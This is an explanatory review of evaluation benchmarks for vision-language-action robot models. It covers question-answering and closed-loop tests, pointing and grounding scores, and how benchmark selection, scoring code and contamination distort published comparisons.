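# Choosing evaluation suites for vision-language-action models: grounding, 3D spatial reasoning, tool use and robot video

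## The models and the two kinds of test they face

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into robot movements. Researchers use VLAs mainly for manipulation, in which a robot arm picks up, places, opens or stacks things. They measure progress with benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of test items or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can choose from dozens of benchmarks, and the ones they run and report together form an evaluation suite. Some benchmarks measure how well a robot completes tasks. Others measure abilities that good movement seems to depend on, such as finding the right object in a picture or judging which of two things is closer.

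### Models that answer and models that act

Developers usually make a VLA by starting from a vision-language model (VLM) that already links pictures to words and attaching a component that produces motion. A VLM takes images or video together with text and answers in text, which may include coordinates that mark a spot in the image. *ELAN4D* (2026) describes π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, as combining a VLM called PaliGemma with an "action expert". In the *CogACT2* (2026) VLA, a small VLM encodes the images and the instruction, and a second network maps the result to actions.

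By default CogACT2 receives four images. Three are current views, from a main camera and from a camera on each wrist, and the fourth is the main camera's view from one second earlier. Many VLAs also receive the robot's own state, such as the position of the arm and the opening of the gripper. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), the whole arrangement is a single function:

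A = π(o, ℓ, S)

Here o is what the cameras see, ℓ is the instruction and S is the robot's state over the last few time steps. The output A, called an action chunk, is a grid of numbers with one row for each of the next H time steps. In ELAN4D each row holds seven numbers. Three shift the gripper's position, three change its rotation and one opens or closes it. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses ten numbers per arm because it describes rotation with six, and its output, like ELAN4D's, contains no words.

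An embodied reasoning model, such as Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, is a VLM that developers have trained or tested for the questions a robot must settle before it acts, like where to grasp an object or what to do next. It outputs text, so another system has to carry out the movement. A world-action model (WAM) outputs actions, as a VLA does, and also predicts how the scene will change, in some designs by generating video of the next few moments.

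An LLM agent is a general language model that drives a robot through a fixed software harness, without any robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that no learned controller stand between the language model and the robot, and that the language model not be fine-tuned for the evaluation. At each turn, the harness supplies three camera views, the state of both arms and the number of steps left. The model must then call one of two tools, either to set a target position, rotation or gripper opening for one or both arms, or to give up. Conventional software checks the target, then either plans and executes a path for the joints or returns an error so that the model can try again. The next observation includes the gap between the requested position and the one the arm reached.

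Zhang and colleagues ran this on the 42 simulated tasks of RoboDojo, a two-arm benchmark released in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% of its attempts and ranked above all 40 policies on the public leaderboard, while GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% through the same harness. An LLM agent's score depends on the harness as well as the model. The agent in *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which uses calibrated 3D perception and software that previews each trajectory before the arm moves, reached 57.7% on the same 42 tasks, compared with 22.5% under the earlier interface. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), nine language models controlled a real two-arm robot on six tasks, and performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026.

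A policy is any system that chooses a robot's actions from observations. VLAs, WAMs and LLM agents that control robots are all policies, but a VLM that only answers questions is not.

### Questions and rollouts

In a question-answering test, the model receives images or video with a question and is scored only on its answer, and no robot moves. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts, observes the result and acts again, either in simulation or on a real robot. Each attempt at a task is called a rollout. Because a VLA predicts several actions at once, the robot often executes more than one before the model receives a new observation. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face runs π0.5 on the LIBERO benchmark, the robot executes ten actions between observations, according to the company's *LIBERO* documentation.

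Pointing questions are the question-answering items closest to what a robot needs. For example, a model might see a photograph of a cluttered desk with the prompt "Point to a free spot to the right of the keyboard" and reply with a pair of image coordinates. The test's creators have already outlined the acceptable region, called a mask, and the answer is correct only if the point lands inside it, with no partial credit for a near miss. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes two benchmarks that work this way, RefSpatial-Bench, with 200 items, and Where2Place, with 100.

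Multiple choice is more common, and ten of the twelve question-answering benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan compared use it. In a spatial item, the model might get an image of a kitchen counter and have to pick the letter for the kettle's position relative to the toaster, with the options left, right, in front and behind. Guessing gets a quarter of such items right, whereas a random point almost always misses a small mask, so 40% on a four-option test is a weaker result than 40% on a pointing test.

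The answer options can shift that baseline. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) includes an item based on video from a supermarket. The robot's overall goal is a pickup in the produce section, it is already holding an onion, and the model must choose the next subtask. The correct answer is to put the onion into the bag in the cart, and the only real alternative is to take an onion from the shelf. Options C and D both read "None", so a guess between the two real options is right half the time.

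A task from LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a closed-loop test works. The instruction is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The simulator sets a cabinet, a black bowl and a plate on a kitchen table, with the bowl somewhere inside a patch about five centimetres square. In Hugging Face's version, the policy receives a main camera view, a wrist camera view and eight numbers for the robot's state, and it returns actions of seven numbers each. The simulator moves the arm and renders new images, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the software checks whether the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it. The rollout succeeds once both conditions are true and fails if it reaches the step limit first (600 steps in the original paper). Neither condition involves the plate, so a robot that sweeps it onto the floor on the way to the drawer still succeeds.

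Most tests of grounding (linking words to the right object, region or point), spatial reasoning and video understanding are question-answering tests. Developers run them on a VLM or a separate embodied reasoning model because many VLAs output only actions, so they cannot choose a multiple-choice answer or mark a point in an image. The 51 models in Navasardyan and Davtyan's comparison are general-purpose VLMs and models trained for robotics or spatial tasks, not policies that move an arm. When a pointing score appears near a robot's success rate, it therefore often comes from a different network, or from the VLM before it was trained to act. That training can change the VLM's weights, so the score does not show how much of the ability the finished VLA keeps. LLM agents are the exception, since the same model can answer the questions and control the robot.

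### Success rate and partial credit

The basic measure in closed-loop tests is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 rollouts on RoboDojo, a success rate of 22.48%.

A robot that never touched the bowl and one that dropped it a centimetre short of the drawer both count as failures in a success rate. Some benchmarks therefore give failed rollouts partial credit for getting part of the way. RoboDojo reports both a success rate and a partial-credit score, and GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score is 28.97 out of 100.

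Rules for partial credit differ between benchmarks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which pools 395,092 trials from four sources, sets them out for each benchmark. A failed LIBERO rollout earns the share of goal conditions that hold at the end, so an open drawer with the bowl still on the table earns 0.5. Only nine of the 40 LIBERO tasks used have more than one condition, and a failure on the others earns nothing. For most SimplerEnv tasks, a failure earns 0.5 if the policy completed the first stage, such as a stable grasp. RoboTwin 2.0 records only success or failure. Partial credit raised the average from 10.2% to 14.3% on RoboDojo and from 55.0% to 63.0% on SimplerEnv, but only from 91.9% to 93.1% on LIBERO. Comparing one model's partial-credit score with another's plain success rate can therefore show a gap of several points even when the models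 perform equally well.

### Five simulated benchmarks

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) names five simulated benchmarks as the most widely reported in manipulation research.

LIBERO is the most popular benchmark, with 79 papers reporting results on it in March 2026 alone, although a high score there is weak evidence of general skill. Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot keeps learning over time. It has 130 tasks, but VLA developers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's location changes. LIBERO-Object changes the object, LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene and changes the goal, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. The number of rollouts varies. Hugging Face recommends 10 per task, or 400 in total, while Yang and colleagues ran 50 per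 task.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a policy can follow several instructions in a row. It defines 34 tasks at a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and coloured blocks, and combines them into 1,000 chains of five. In one chain, the policy must open the drawer, push a block into it, pick the object out, stack the blocks and close the drawer. The policy receives the next instruction only after completing the current one, and the usual score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5. In the paper's best result, the baseline policy completed the first instruction in 48.9% of chains and all five in 0.08%. Adding the completion rates for the five steps gives an average score of 0.65.

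SimplerEnv simulates two real robot setups, one with Google's robot and one with the small WidowX arm. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a cheaper substitute for real-robot tests of policies trained on real-robot data. Its scenes are meant to be realistic enough that policies rank in the same order as in reality, but not to be exact replicas. The tasks are short, such as picking up a Coke can or putting a carrot on a plate. The WidowX part has only 24 trials for each of its four tasks, so one extra success raises its overall score by about one percentage point. *GIFT* (2026) repeats every WidowX trial five times for this reason.

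*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) combines ten floor plans with twelve styles to make 120 kitchen scenes. Of its 100 tasks, 25 need a single skill, such as turning a knob, and 75 chain several skills together. A successor, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), expands this to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens. Of four policies trained on 300 tasks, the best, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 43.0% of single-skill rollouts but only 4.4% of rollouts on multi-step tasks missing from its training data.

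*RoboTwin 2.0* (2025) presents 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, drawing on 731 objects in 147 categories. Each task has a clean version and a randomized one, which varies conditions such as table clutter and lighting. Yang and colleagues estimate that a policy that succeeds half the time on the clean version of a typical task would succeed about 8% of the time on the randomized version.

### Why the choice of tests is a problem

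The choice of benchmarks matters more because developers don't all run the same ones. Navasardyan and Davtyan write that each vendor reports a new model on a "hand-picked set of benchmarks", and that the sets barely overlap. They had to run 159 missing evaluations themselves to compare models on twelve tests. A hand-picked set can also test the same ability repeatedly. For example, the report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 includes four benchmarks that involve pointing.

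The same thing happens with policies. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues collected, 19 had results on only one of the four benchmarks, even after the researchers added many runs of their own, and only 13 had results on both a one-arm and a two-arm benchmark. Selection also affects what published scores mean. Jiang and colleagues point out that authors tune their methods for the benchmarks they choose to report, so nearly every new paper claims the best result on every benchmark it reports.

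Running every benchmark is expensive. RoboTwin 2.0 takes up to 10,000 rollouts per policy, at 100 for each version of each task. Testing an LLM agent also means paying for calls to the language model. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100 calls per rollout, or as many as 210,000 for a full RoboDojo run of 2,100 rollouts, and they ran DeepSeek-Flash on only 420 rollouts because of the cost. Real robots are slower still, and unsafe actions damaged equipment in the same team's hardware tests. Most simulated benchmarks also come with their own demonstrations, and developers fine-tune a policy on these before testing it, so adding a closed-loop benchmark to a suite often requires another training run.

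## From a list of abilities to a list of candidate tests

Developers who can't run every benchmark usually list the abilities a model needs and then look for tests of each one. *ABot-ER* (2026), a report on an embodied reasoning model, illustrates its list with an example task. A person lays out "6 + 9" on a table using blocks with dots on them, and the robot has to place two more blocks that read 15. The robot must know which block is on the person's left, how many dots each block has, whether the block it just moved landed on the table or fell, which digit to place first, and exactly where to grip and let go. Each of these questions belongs to a different ability group, and the answers take different forms, such as a number or a few words for the dot count, a plan for the order of steps, and image coordinates for the grip. The developers matched each group with existing benchmarks, twelve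 in all.

### Three lists from 2026

*PhysBrain 1.5* (DeepCybo, September 2026) has a longer list of 28 benchmarks, sorted by the steps a robot goes through: seeing a flat image, working out the 3D layout, planning, picking a target point and tracing a path to it. For two later steps, carrying out the movement and seeing what changed, the report has only example predictions, made without running a robot. *ME-Brain-1.0*, from the same month, assigns 26 benchmarks to four abilities. In the table below, affordance means what an object or part of it allows one to do, such as pulling a handle.

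| Report | Ability groups and number of benchmarks | What the list leaves thin |
|---|---|---|
| *PhysBrain 1.5* | Basic visual perception 2; 3D and multi-view understanding 9; reasoning and planning 6; pointing and affordance 9; motion paths 2 | Motion paths; no group for noticing and correcting failures |
| *ME-Brain-1.0* | Physical understanding 15; task planning 3; action execution 4; failure correction 4 | Planning |
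| *ABot-ER* | Spatial relations 3; scene state 3; events over time 1; long action sequences 3; pointing and affordance 2 | Events over time; pointing |

The group names are a poor guide to what the tests measure. VSI-Bench asks about the number, size and distance of objects in filmed rooms. *PhysBrain 1.5* lists it under 3D understanding, *ABot-ER* under spatial relations and *ME-Brain-1.0* under "action execution", although the test doesn't involve executing any actions. ERQA, 400 multiple-choice questions from Google's robotics team, also appears under three different headings. The ABot-ER developers acknowledge that some of their tests overlap, and that they put ERQA under spatial relations because that is its main emphasis.

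The number of tests in a group also sets its weight. The overall score in *PhysBrain 1.5* is a plain average of 28 benchmarks, so the 3D and pointing groups carry nearly two thirds of the weight and the motion-path group carries 7%. On that average, GPT-6 Astra leads the PhysBrain model by 73.3 to 72.5. Averaging within each group first, and then across the five groups, reverses the order, with 77.1 for PhysBrain and 76.7 for Astra. Neither weighting is obviously right, and when two models are this close, the winner depends on how many pointing tests the developers included.

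### Comparison tables as arguments

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a table comparing it with older ones. These tables are a quick source of candidates, but they are also arguments for preferring the new test. *Point-It-Out* (2025), whose own test asks for points, boxes and motion paths, lists eight older benchmarks and marks whether each one requires an answer located in the image. Five don't require one. The paper objects that multiple choice measures localization only indirectly. A model that has to say which of several paths reaches a mug only needs to recognise a good path, and the right one is always among the options, whereas a robot reaching for the mug has no options to choose from.

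The objection is sound for tests meant to show where a robot should reach. It is much weaker for a question such as which of two objects is closer, because that question has only a few possible answers. The other three benchmarks in the table, Where2Place, RoboRefIt and RefSpatial-Bench, do ask for locations, so the researchers criticize them for being narrow instead. Where2Place and RoboRefIt cover only indoor scenes and simple targets, and RefSpatial-Bench covers only spatial relations.

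Dissanayake and colleagues use a similar table to make a different complaint, that none of the six older benchmarks has annotated reasoning steps. Their own benchmark scores a model's written reasoning as well as its answer, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. However, the same table lists only 1,112 questions for their benchmark, far fewer than the 6,676 in Robo2VLM-1 and the 5,636 in PBench.

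Developers should check the entries before relying on them. *Point-It-Out* lists 600 questions for the Cosmos-Reason1 benchmark, but Dissanayake and colleagues give 510. It lists 231 for Where2Place, which Navasardyan and Davtyan ran with 100. It also describes EmbSpatial-Bench as a planning test, while *ABot-ER* scores it as multiple choice. Neither table has a column for how widely a test separates models or whether its scores correlate with success on a robot, and someone choosing a suite needs to know both.

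### Why developers drop a candidate

Some candidates can be ruled out because of their answer format. In the ABot-ER setup, the pointing test VABench-Point expects eight points in a tagged list, while Where2Place expects one to three points in another notation. During development, the VABench-Point score varied by 45 points between saved versions of the model from a single training run. After the developers aligned the output format and rebuilt the training targets, the range fell to 3.5 points. A test this sensitive to notation and training labels may be a poor measure of whether the model can find the right spot.

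Other candidates have too few items. Q-Spatial-Bench, which tests distance estimation, has 101 in the version that the DeepCybo team used. Their model scored 81.2% and RoboBrain 2.5 scored 76.2%, a difference of five questions. The margin of error on a score near 80% is about eight points either way. ViewSpatial-Bench has 5,712 questions and a margin of little more than one point, yet both tests count equally in the average. RoboFail-Planning seems to be even smaller. The six models in *ME-Brain-1.0* have only three different scores on it, 53.3, 56.7 and 63.3, as would be expected from a test with about 30 items.

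Unclear scoring code is harder to spot, because a badly computed score looks like any other score. Suppose a model has to point to all ten cups on a table and marks only one of them, correctly. It gets 100% if the rule counts the share of its points that land on a cup, and 10% if the rule counts the share of cups it found. The DeepCybo team came across both rules in the toolkit they were using and replaced them with a single measure:

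F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of points that land on a valid target, and R is the share of targets found. The one-cup answer now gets 18%. The team also replaced the toolkit's loose boxes for RoboRefIt with exact outlines, since a point can land inside a box but miss the object.

Differences like these affect published comparisons. RynnBrain 1.1, an open embodied reasoning model, scores 74.9 on VSI-Bench in *ME-Brain-1.0* and 65.9 in *PhysBrain 1.5*. The gap is larger than the lead either paper reports for its own model over the strongest open rival on the overall average. Ready-made code probably also influences which tests are chosen, since 22 of the 28 benchmarks in *PhysBrain 1.5* came from one existing toolkit.

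Licences can be an obstacle for companies. The two pointing stages of *Point-It-Out* use images from five datasets, and the paper lists non-commercial licences for four of them. A company's lawyers have to decide whether testing a product under development counts as commercial use.

Leaked answers are a more serious reason to reject a result. In one development round, the ABot-ER model scored 100 on EB-ALFRED, a test with 300 episodes of simulated household tasks. Its scores on the other planning tests had hardly changed, so the developers investigated. The software had written the summary after only 12 episodes, all of them successes. The score over all 300 episodes was 27, but that was also unusable because the training data contained official test trajectories. The developers removed three whole data sources, with 23,565 records, and started the next round from the original pretrained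 model.

Training on a benchmark's own training questions is legitimate, but it makes the test score harder to interpret. PhysBrain, for example, was trained on the training set of MindCube, which tests spatial reasoning from limited views. It scored 86.2 on the test questions, compared with 33.9 for its base model, but some of that gain may come from familiarity with the type of question.

Developers also have reason to drop a test when nearly every model does well on it. All twelve models compared in *PhysBrain 1.5* score between 84.9 and 90.0 on CV-Bench, a test of basic visual perception, with GPT-6 Astra lowest. VABench-Point separates the same models by at least 60 points, though some of that spread may come from answer format again. ACE-Brain-0.5 scored 5.3 on it but 56.0 on Where2Place.

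### Selecting items with A2Eval

Cost is a reason to cut items as well as whole benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A2Eval*, a paper from February 2026, gave this job to language models. They started with ten question-answering benchmarks, including ERQA, VSI-Bench and Where2Place, which had 24,519 items between them. The selection works as follows:

1. A "proposer" agent, which runs on Gemini 3 Pro, reads descriptions of the ten benchmarks and writes a list of ability dimensions with a definition of each.
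2. A "reviewer" agent criticises the list for overlap, gaps and imbalance. The proposer revises it, with a record of earlier versions and criticisms, until the list stops changing.
3. Five voters, which run on GPT-4o, each assign every item to one dimension, and the majority decides. The reviewer then sees how many items each dimension has and can recommend merging the small ones. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the list is stable.
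4. Software converts the text and images of each item into a list of numbers, so that similar items end up close together, and sorts the items in each dimension into 500 clusters.
5. The software keeps the item nearest the centre of each cluster. A dimension with fewer than 500 items keeps all of them.

The agents settled on eight dimensions. The source benchmarks were very uneven across them.

| Dimension | Source items | Share of source | Items kept |
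|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and geometric reasoning | 10,565 | 43.1% | 500 |
| Perception and object grounding | 6,218 | 25.4% | 500 |
| Counting and measuring | 3,185 | 13.0% | 500 |
| Scene and action understanding | 1,864 | 7.6% | 500 |
| Decisions and task planning | 1,104 | 4.5% | 500 |
| Affordance and function | 773 | 3.2% | 500 |
| Changes in a scene over time | 425 | 1.7% | 425 |
| Physical and causal reasoning | 366 | 1.5% | 366 |

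The paper reports that the reduced suite has 3,781 items, a cut of 85%, although the rows add up to 3,791. Five experts reviewed a sample of items to check the assignments, and the agents' labels agreed well with theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the check was not fully independent, because GPT-4o had done the original assigning and had also suggested labels to the experts beforehand.

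The reduced suite takes much less time to run. On eight GPUs, the largest Qwen3-VL model in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, took 412.9 hours (about 3,300 GPU hours) on the ten benchmarks and 89.4 hours on the reduced suite, which is 4.6 times faster. The version without long reasoning went from 56.0 hours to 14.5, so the choice of mode affects run time more than the choice of items does. Across the seven models that the researchers timed, total time fell by 77%. The number of items fell by 85%, so the remaining items must take longer to run on average than the removed ones.

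Two more agents write the code that runs each model and scores its answers, test it in a sandbox, and fix it when it fails. On three models, the final scores came within about 3% of those from reference code, or roughly two points on a score of 60. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But the top three models on the reduced suite are less than half a point apart, so a two-point error could easily change their order.

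### Whether the reduced suite ranks models better

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also claim that balancing the abilities corrects distorted rankings. They had people rate 13 models and compared each suite's ranking with the human one using Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two lists order the same models on a scale from -1 to 1. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 for the original ten benchmarks and 0.85 for the reduced suite.

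This is a very small improvement. By the paper's scores, the original benchmarks order 14 of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen models differently from the human raters, and the reduced suite orders 11 differently. With so few models, a rough 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. The two biggest disagreements also remain after the rebalancing. Both versions rank the largest InternVL-3.5 model second and InternVL-3.5-30B seventh, while the raters ranked them sixth and twelfth.

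The researchers highlight a ranking that the reduced suite improved. It puts a newer 30-billion-parameter Qwen model above an older 72-billion-parameter one, and the raters also scored the newer model higher, by 62.5 to 61.3. The researchers don't discuss a ranking that got worse, that of the largest Qwen3-VL model without long reasoning. The raters and the original benchmarks both put it third, but the reduced suite puts it sixth.

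The human ratings are also a weak reference for a robot suite. Raters watched eight videos of places such as a home and a warehouse, each 15 to 30 seconds long, and read the models' step-by-step plans for tasks like putting shoes on a rack and loading a washing machine. No robot carried out the plans. The raters used eight equally weighted criteria, which the researchers had designed to mirror the suite's eight dimensions. This favors an equally weighted suite over the original benchmarks, yet the suite gained only 0.02 over them.

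The evidence for running fewer items is stronger. The reduced suite has a correlation of 0.94 with the full set of benchmarks. A smaller sample that kept the original proportions, with no balancing, reached 0.98, and its agreement with the human raters was 0.81. So developers who mainly want to save money can probably use a proportional sample and get nearly the same ranking as with the full set.

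### What the lists leave out

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that their eight dimensions are comprehensive because only 19 of the 24,519 items fitted none of them. But the agents derived the dimensions from those same ten benchmarks, so an ability missing from all ten could not appear on the list. Hand-made lists have the same problem when developers start from tests already in common use.

Physical safety is one of the clearest gaps. Google DeepMind built its ASIMOV benchmarks to test whether a model recognises dangerous situations and instructions, but none of the three lists above includes them among its embodied benchmarks. *PhysBrain 1.5* covers safety only through a few questions in the Point-It-Out test, which are scored as part of its pointing average. Dissanayake and colleagues, however, include risk assessment among their ten task types and score the safety of a model's reasoning.

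Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that earlier safety tests rely too much on rule-following and yes-or-no judgments. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer sequence of events. It also distinguishes situations in which the robot should recover by itself from those in which a human should step in, a difference that a success rate doesn't show.

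None of the three lists has a memory group either. A robot may need to find something that is now hidden behind a box, repeat an action a set number of times or put an object back where it was. *ME-Brain-1.0* cites these needs as reasons for adding memory to its robot policy, yet its 26 embodied benchmarks have no memory group. Video tests such as VSI-Bench require some recall, but only within one clip, and the model does nothing that changes the scene.

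*EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) suggests that good scores elsewhere don't make up for the gap. The best model that received the full history, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 64.2% success. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reached 52.4% and MiMo-Embodied, an open embodied reasoning model, reached 38.8%; neither beat the strongest open general-purpose model. A developer who picked a model by its pointing and spatial scores could therefore end up with one that loses track of what it has already done.

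Targets that are absent from the scene get little attention too. If someone asks for the red mug and there isn't one, the robot should report that instead of reaching for the nearest cup. A pointing test in which every item has a valid target can't catch this mistake, because a model that always gives coordinates loses no points for doing so. When the target is absent, *PhysBrain 1.5* accepts only an explicit "no object" answer, but it gives no separate score for these cases. It does include POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there, but as one of its general image tests, outside the 28.

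*ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026) has a more direct test. Its developers wrote 2,591 questions of 14 types about robot camera images, and one type asks for objects that are not in the picture. They kept the test images out of the training data but trained their model on the same kinds of question, including requests for absent objects, so its score is weaker evidence than a score on a test written by someone else.

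## Tests of grounding: finding and pointing to the right thing

The oldest tests of grounding come from computer vision. The model gets a photograph and a phrase such as "far left person" and must draw a box around the person it describes. Robot developers mostly use newer tests in which the answer is a point, because a robot needs an exact place to reach. The point may be on an object, on an empty patch of table or on the part of an object that the gripper should hold.

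### Boxes around described objects

The standard test for most of the past decade was RefCOCO. *Robust Onion* (2026) explains that its phrases come from a two-player game in which one player described an object in a photograph and the other had to find it. The phrases therefore average only three or four words. *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) reports 142,210 phrases for 50,000 objects in 19,994 images. A companion set, RefCOCO+, leaves out words about location, with phrases such as "plastic cup with just ice". Another, RefCOCOg, has longer descriptions that annotators wrote without a game.

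The scoring software compares the model's box with one that an annotator drew. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

By convention, an answer counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. Suppose the true box around a mug is 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right. The boxes overlap on 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the answer counts as correct. The model's box could be 33 pixels off and still pass. If the mug is nine centimetres wide, a gripper sent to the centre of that box would be three centimetres off target. A threshold of 0.75 allows an error of 14 pixels, and 0.9 allows 5.

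The threshold can also change which model scores higher. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 1,142 items at all three thresholds. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat the newer Qwen3-VL-30B by 54.0% to 44.0% at a threshold of 0.5, but lost by 18.0% to 23.4% at 0.9. The older model found the right object more often, but the newer one drew tighter boxes.

### Why RefCOCO lost its value

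By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on RefCOCO, and some of their remaining errors came from faults in the test itself. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) checked the validation and test items by hand. They found faults in 14% of items in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg, including typos, phrases that didn't match the marked object and badly drawn boxes. When they removed these items, every model they rescored gained 1.6 to 3.1 points. The strongest, CogVLM-Grounding, rose from 92.4% to 94.6% on RefCOCO.

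These gains are much smaller than the error rates, so many of the faulty items must still have been answerable. Based on its two scores, CogVLM-Grounding got credit on roughly 79% of the faulty items, but those items still account for almost 40% of its mistakes. A gap of a point or two between models that both score above 90% may therefore come from the bad labels.

Models can also do well on RefCOCO without using the whole phrase. When Dong and colleagues replaced every phrase with the uninformative "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B still drew the right box for 35.1% of RefCOCO items. Some of this is luck, since many images contain only one other object of the same kind. The researchers also suspect that models benefit from training on data from the same source as the test. When they instead scrambled the word order, turning "a red ball with yellow stripes" into "with yellow red ball stripes a",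 the model's score dropped only from 92.7% to 82.8%.

Ref-Adv is their replacement. Each image has at least three objects of the same kind, one of which fits only part of the description. A language model drafted most of the phrases, and the researchers kept only those that all three annotators judged correct and unambiguous, fewer than one in five. About a fifth of the phrases contain a negation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets 58.3% on Ref-Adv, 41.5% when the words are scrambled, and 21.4% when "the one" replaces the phrase. The evidence that Ref-Adv prevents models from ignoring details is weaker. Deleting one detail from each phrase lowered the model's score by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv, not much more than the 4.7 points on RefCOCO.

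Other successors tried longer descriptions. Chen and colleagues built Ref-L4, whose 45,341 descriptions average 24 words. The best model tested on it, again CogVLM-Grounding, scored 81.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 48.4% at 0.9. But Dong and colleagues point out that a longer description can make an item easier, because a model may find the target by matching any one of several details. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) lists further variants that add graded difficulty, misleading descriptions or several targets. Some newer tests also come with published checks of their labels. For *InstanceBench* (2026), two annotators who had never seen the images reviewed 300 phrases and agreed 91.7% of the time on the kind of reasoning each phrase required.

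### From boxes to points

Bounding boxes are awkward for a robot to act on. The centre of a box around a mug handle is usually the hole, and a patch of empty table has no edges for a box to follow. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also argue in *RoboPIN* that many robot tasks depend more on a location than on a region, such as where to press or put something down.

Pointing tests usually check whether the point lands inside a mask instead. Suppose again that the target is the mug handle, which fits in a box 30 pixels wide and 60 tall but is a strip only 8 pixels thick, running along the top, bottom and outer side. The mask covers only the strip, which is 832 of the box's 1,800 pixels, so a point in the hole is wrong even if it is only a few pixels from the strip. In an example from *ACE-Brain-0.6*, GPT-6 Astra lost credit because its point landed just outside the handle's mask.

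If the annotator had drawn only the box, a model could point anywhere inside it, including the hole, and be marked correct, even though more than half of the box is empty. ACE-Brain-0.6 uses boxes in its own test, RobotGrounding, and acknowledges that this makes the test lenient for thin or hollow objects.

Mask scoring has a different problem with models that prefer to answer with boxes. In *RoboPoint* (2024), the score is the percentage of a model's points that land in the mask, and the researchers turned each box into points by sampling evenly inside it. A perfect box around the mug handle would earn 46%, while a single point on the strip would earn 100%. *Point-It-Out* therefore uses a corrected measure:

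score = IoU(predicted box, mask) / IoU(tightest box, mask)

The perfect box now scores 1, but the formula can give a wrong box a higher score. For example, a frying pan might have a body that fills 100 by 100 pixels and a handle that adds a strip 100 pixels long and 10 wide. The tightest box around the whole pan has an IoU of 0.55 with the mask, while a box around the body alone has an IoU of 0.91. The box that leaves out the handle would therefore score 1.65, unless the software caps the score.

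Point-Bench, the fixed question set from *PointArena* (2025), gives no partial credit. If a question has one target, the scorer checks only the first point. If it has several, the number of points must equal the number of targets and every target must contain a point, so a model that marks nine of ten cups scores zero on that question.

### Five pointing tests and their faults

Where2Place, released with the RoboPoint model, tests whether a model can find free space. A typical request is to point to the empty area to the right of a blue cup. The test has 100 items, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Answers are scored against 2D masks, so a correct point shows that the spot looks empty in the image, but not that the object would fit there or stay upright.

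RefSpatial-Bench has 100 questions about locating an object and 100 about finding a place to put one, all in cluttered indoor scenes. *RoboRefer* (2025), which introduced it, classifies the questions by how many reasoning steps they take. A harder question might ask for the free spot between the plate and the second mug from the left, so the model must find two objects before it can choose a point. Another 77 questions use combinations of relations that are missing from RoboRefer's training data, though other models may have trained on them. Navasardyan and Davtyan found that RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place rank models in nearly the same order.

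RoboSpatial has three kinds of question: whether an object stands in a certain relation to another, whether an object would fit in a space, and where the free space is. The published percentages are consistent with about 350 questions, roughly a third of each kind. Only the free-space questions require pointing. The others are yes-or-no, so a model that guessed on them and got every point wrong would still get about a third of the test right.

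Of the five, Point-It-Out asks a model to locate the widest range of things. Its first stage has about 230 questions about named things, such as "The handle of the second-level drawer". The second has about 270 in which the model must work out the target from a task, such as "Where should I press to flush the toilet?" or "My hand is wet. What can I use to dry it?" The third has 100 requests to draw a path for the gripper. Scores are lowest where a robot most needs precision, with even strong models below 0.5 on object parts and the best below 0.4 on affordances. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

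Point-It-Out has several weaknesses as a manipulation suite. Over a quarter of the questions in the first two stages use pictures of road traffic. The paths have no reference answers, so people and a language model rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers also told some of the models that the target always exists and that they must not answer "there are none", so those models weren't tested on whether they can recognise that an object, such as the red mug, is missing.

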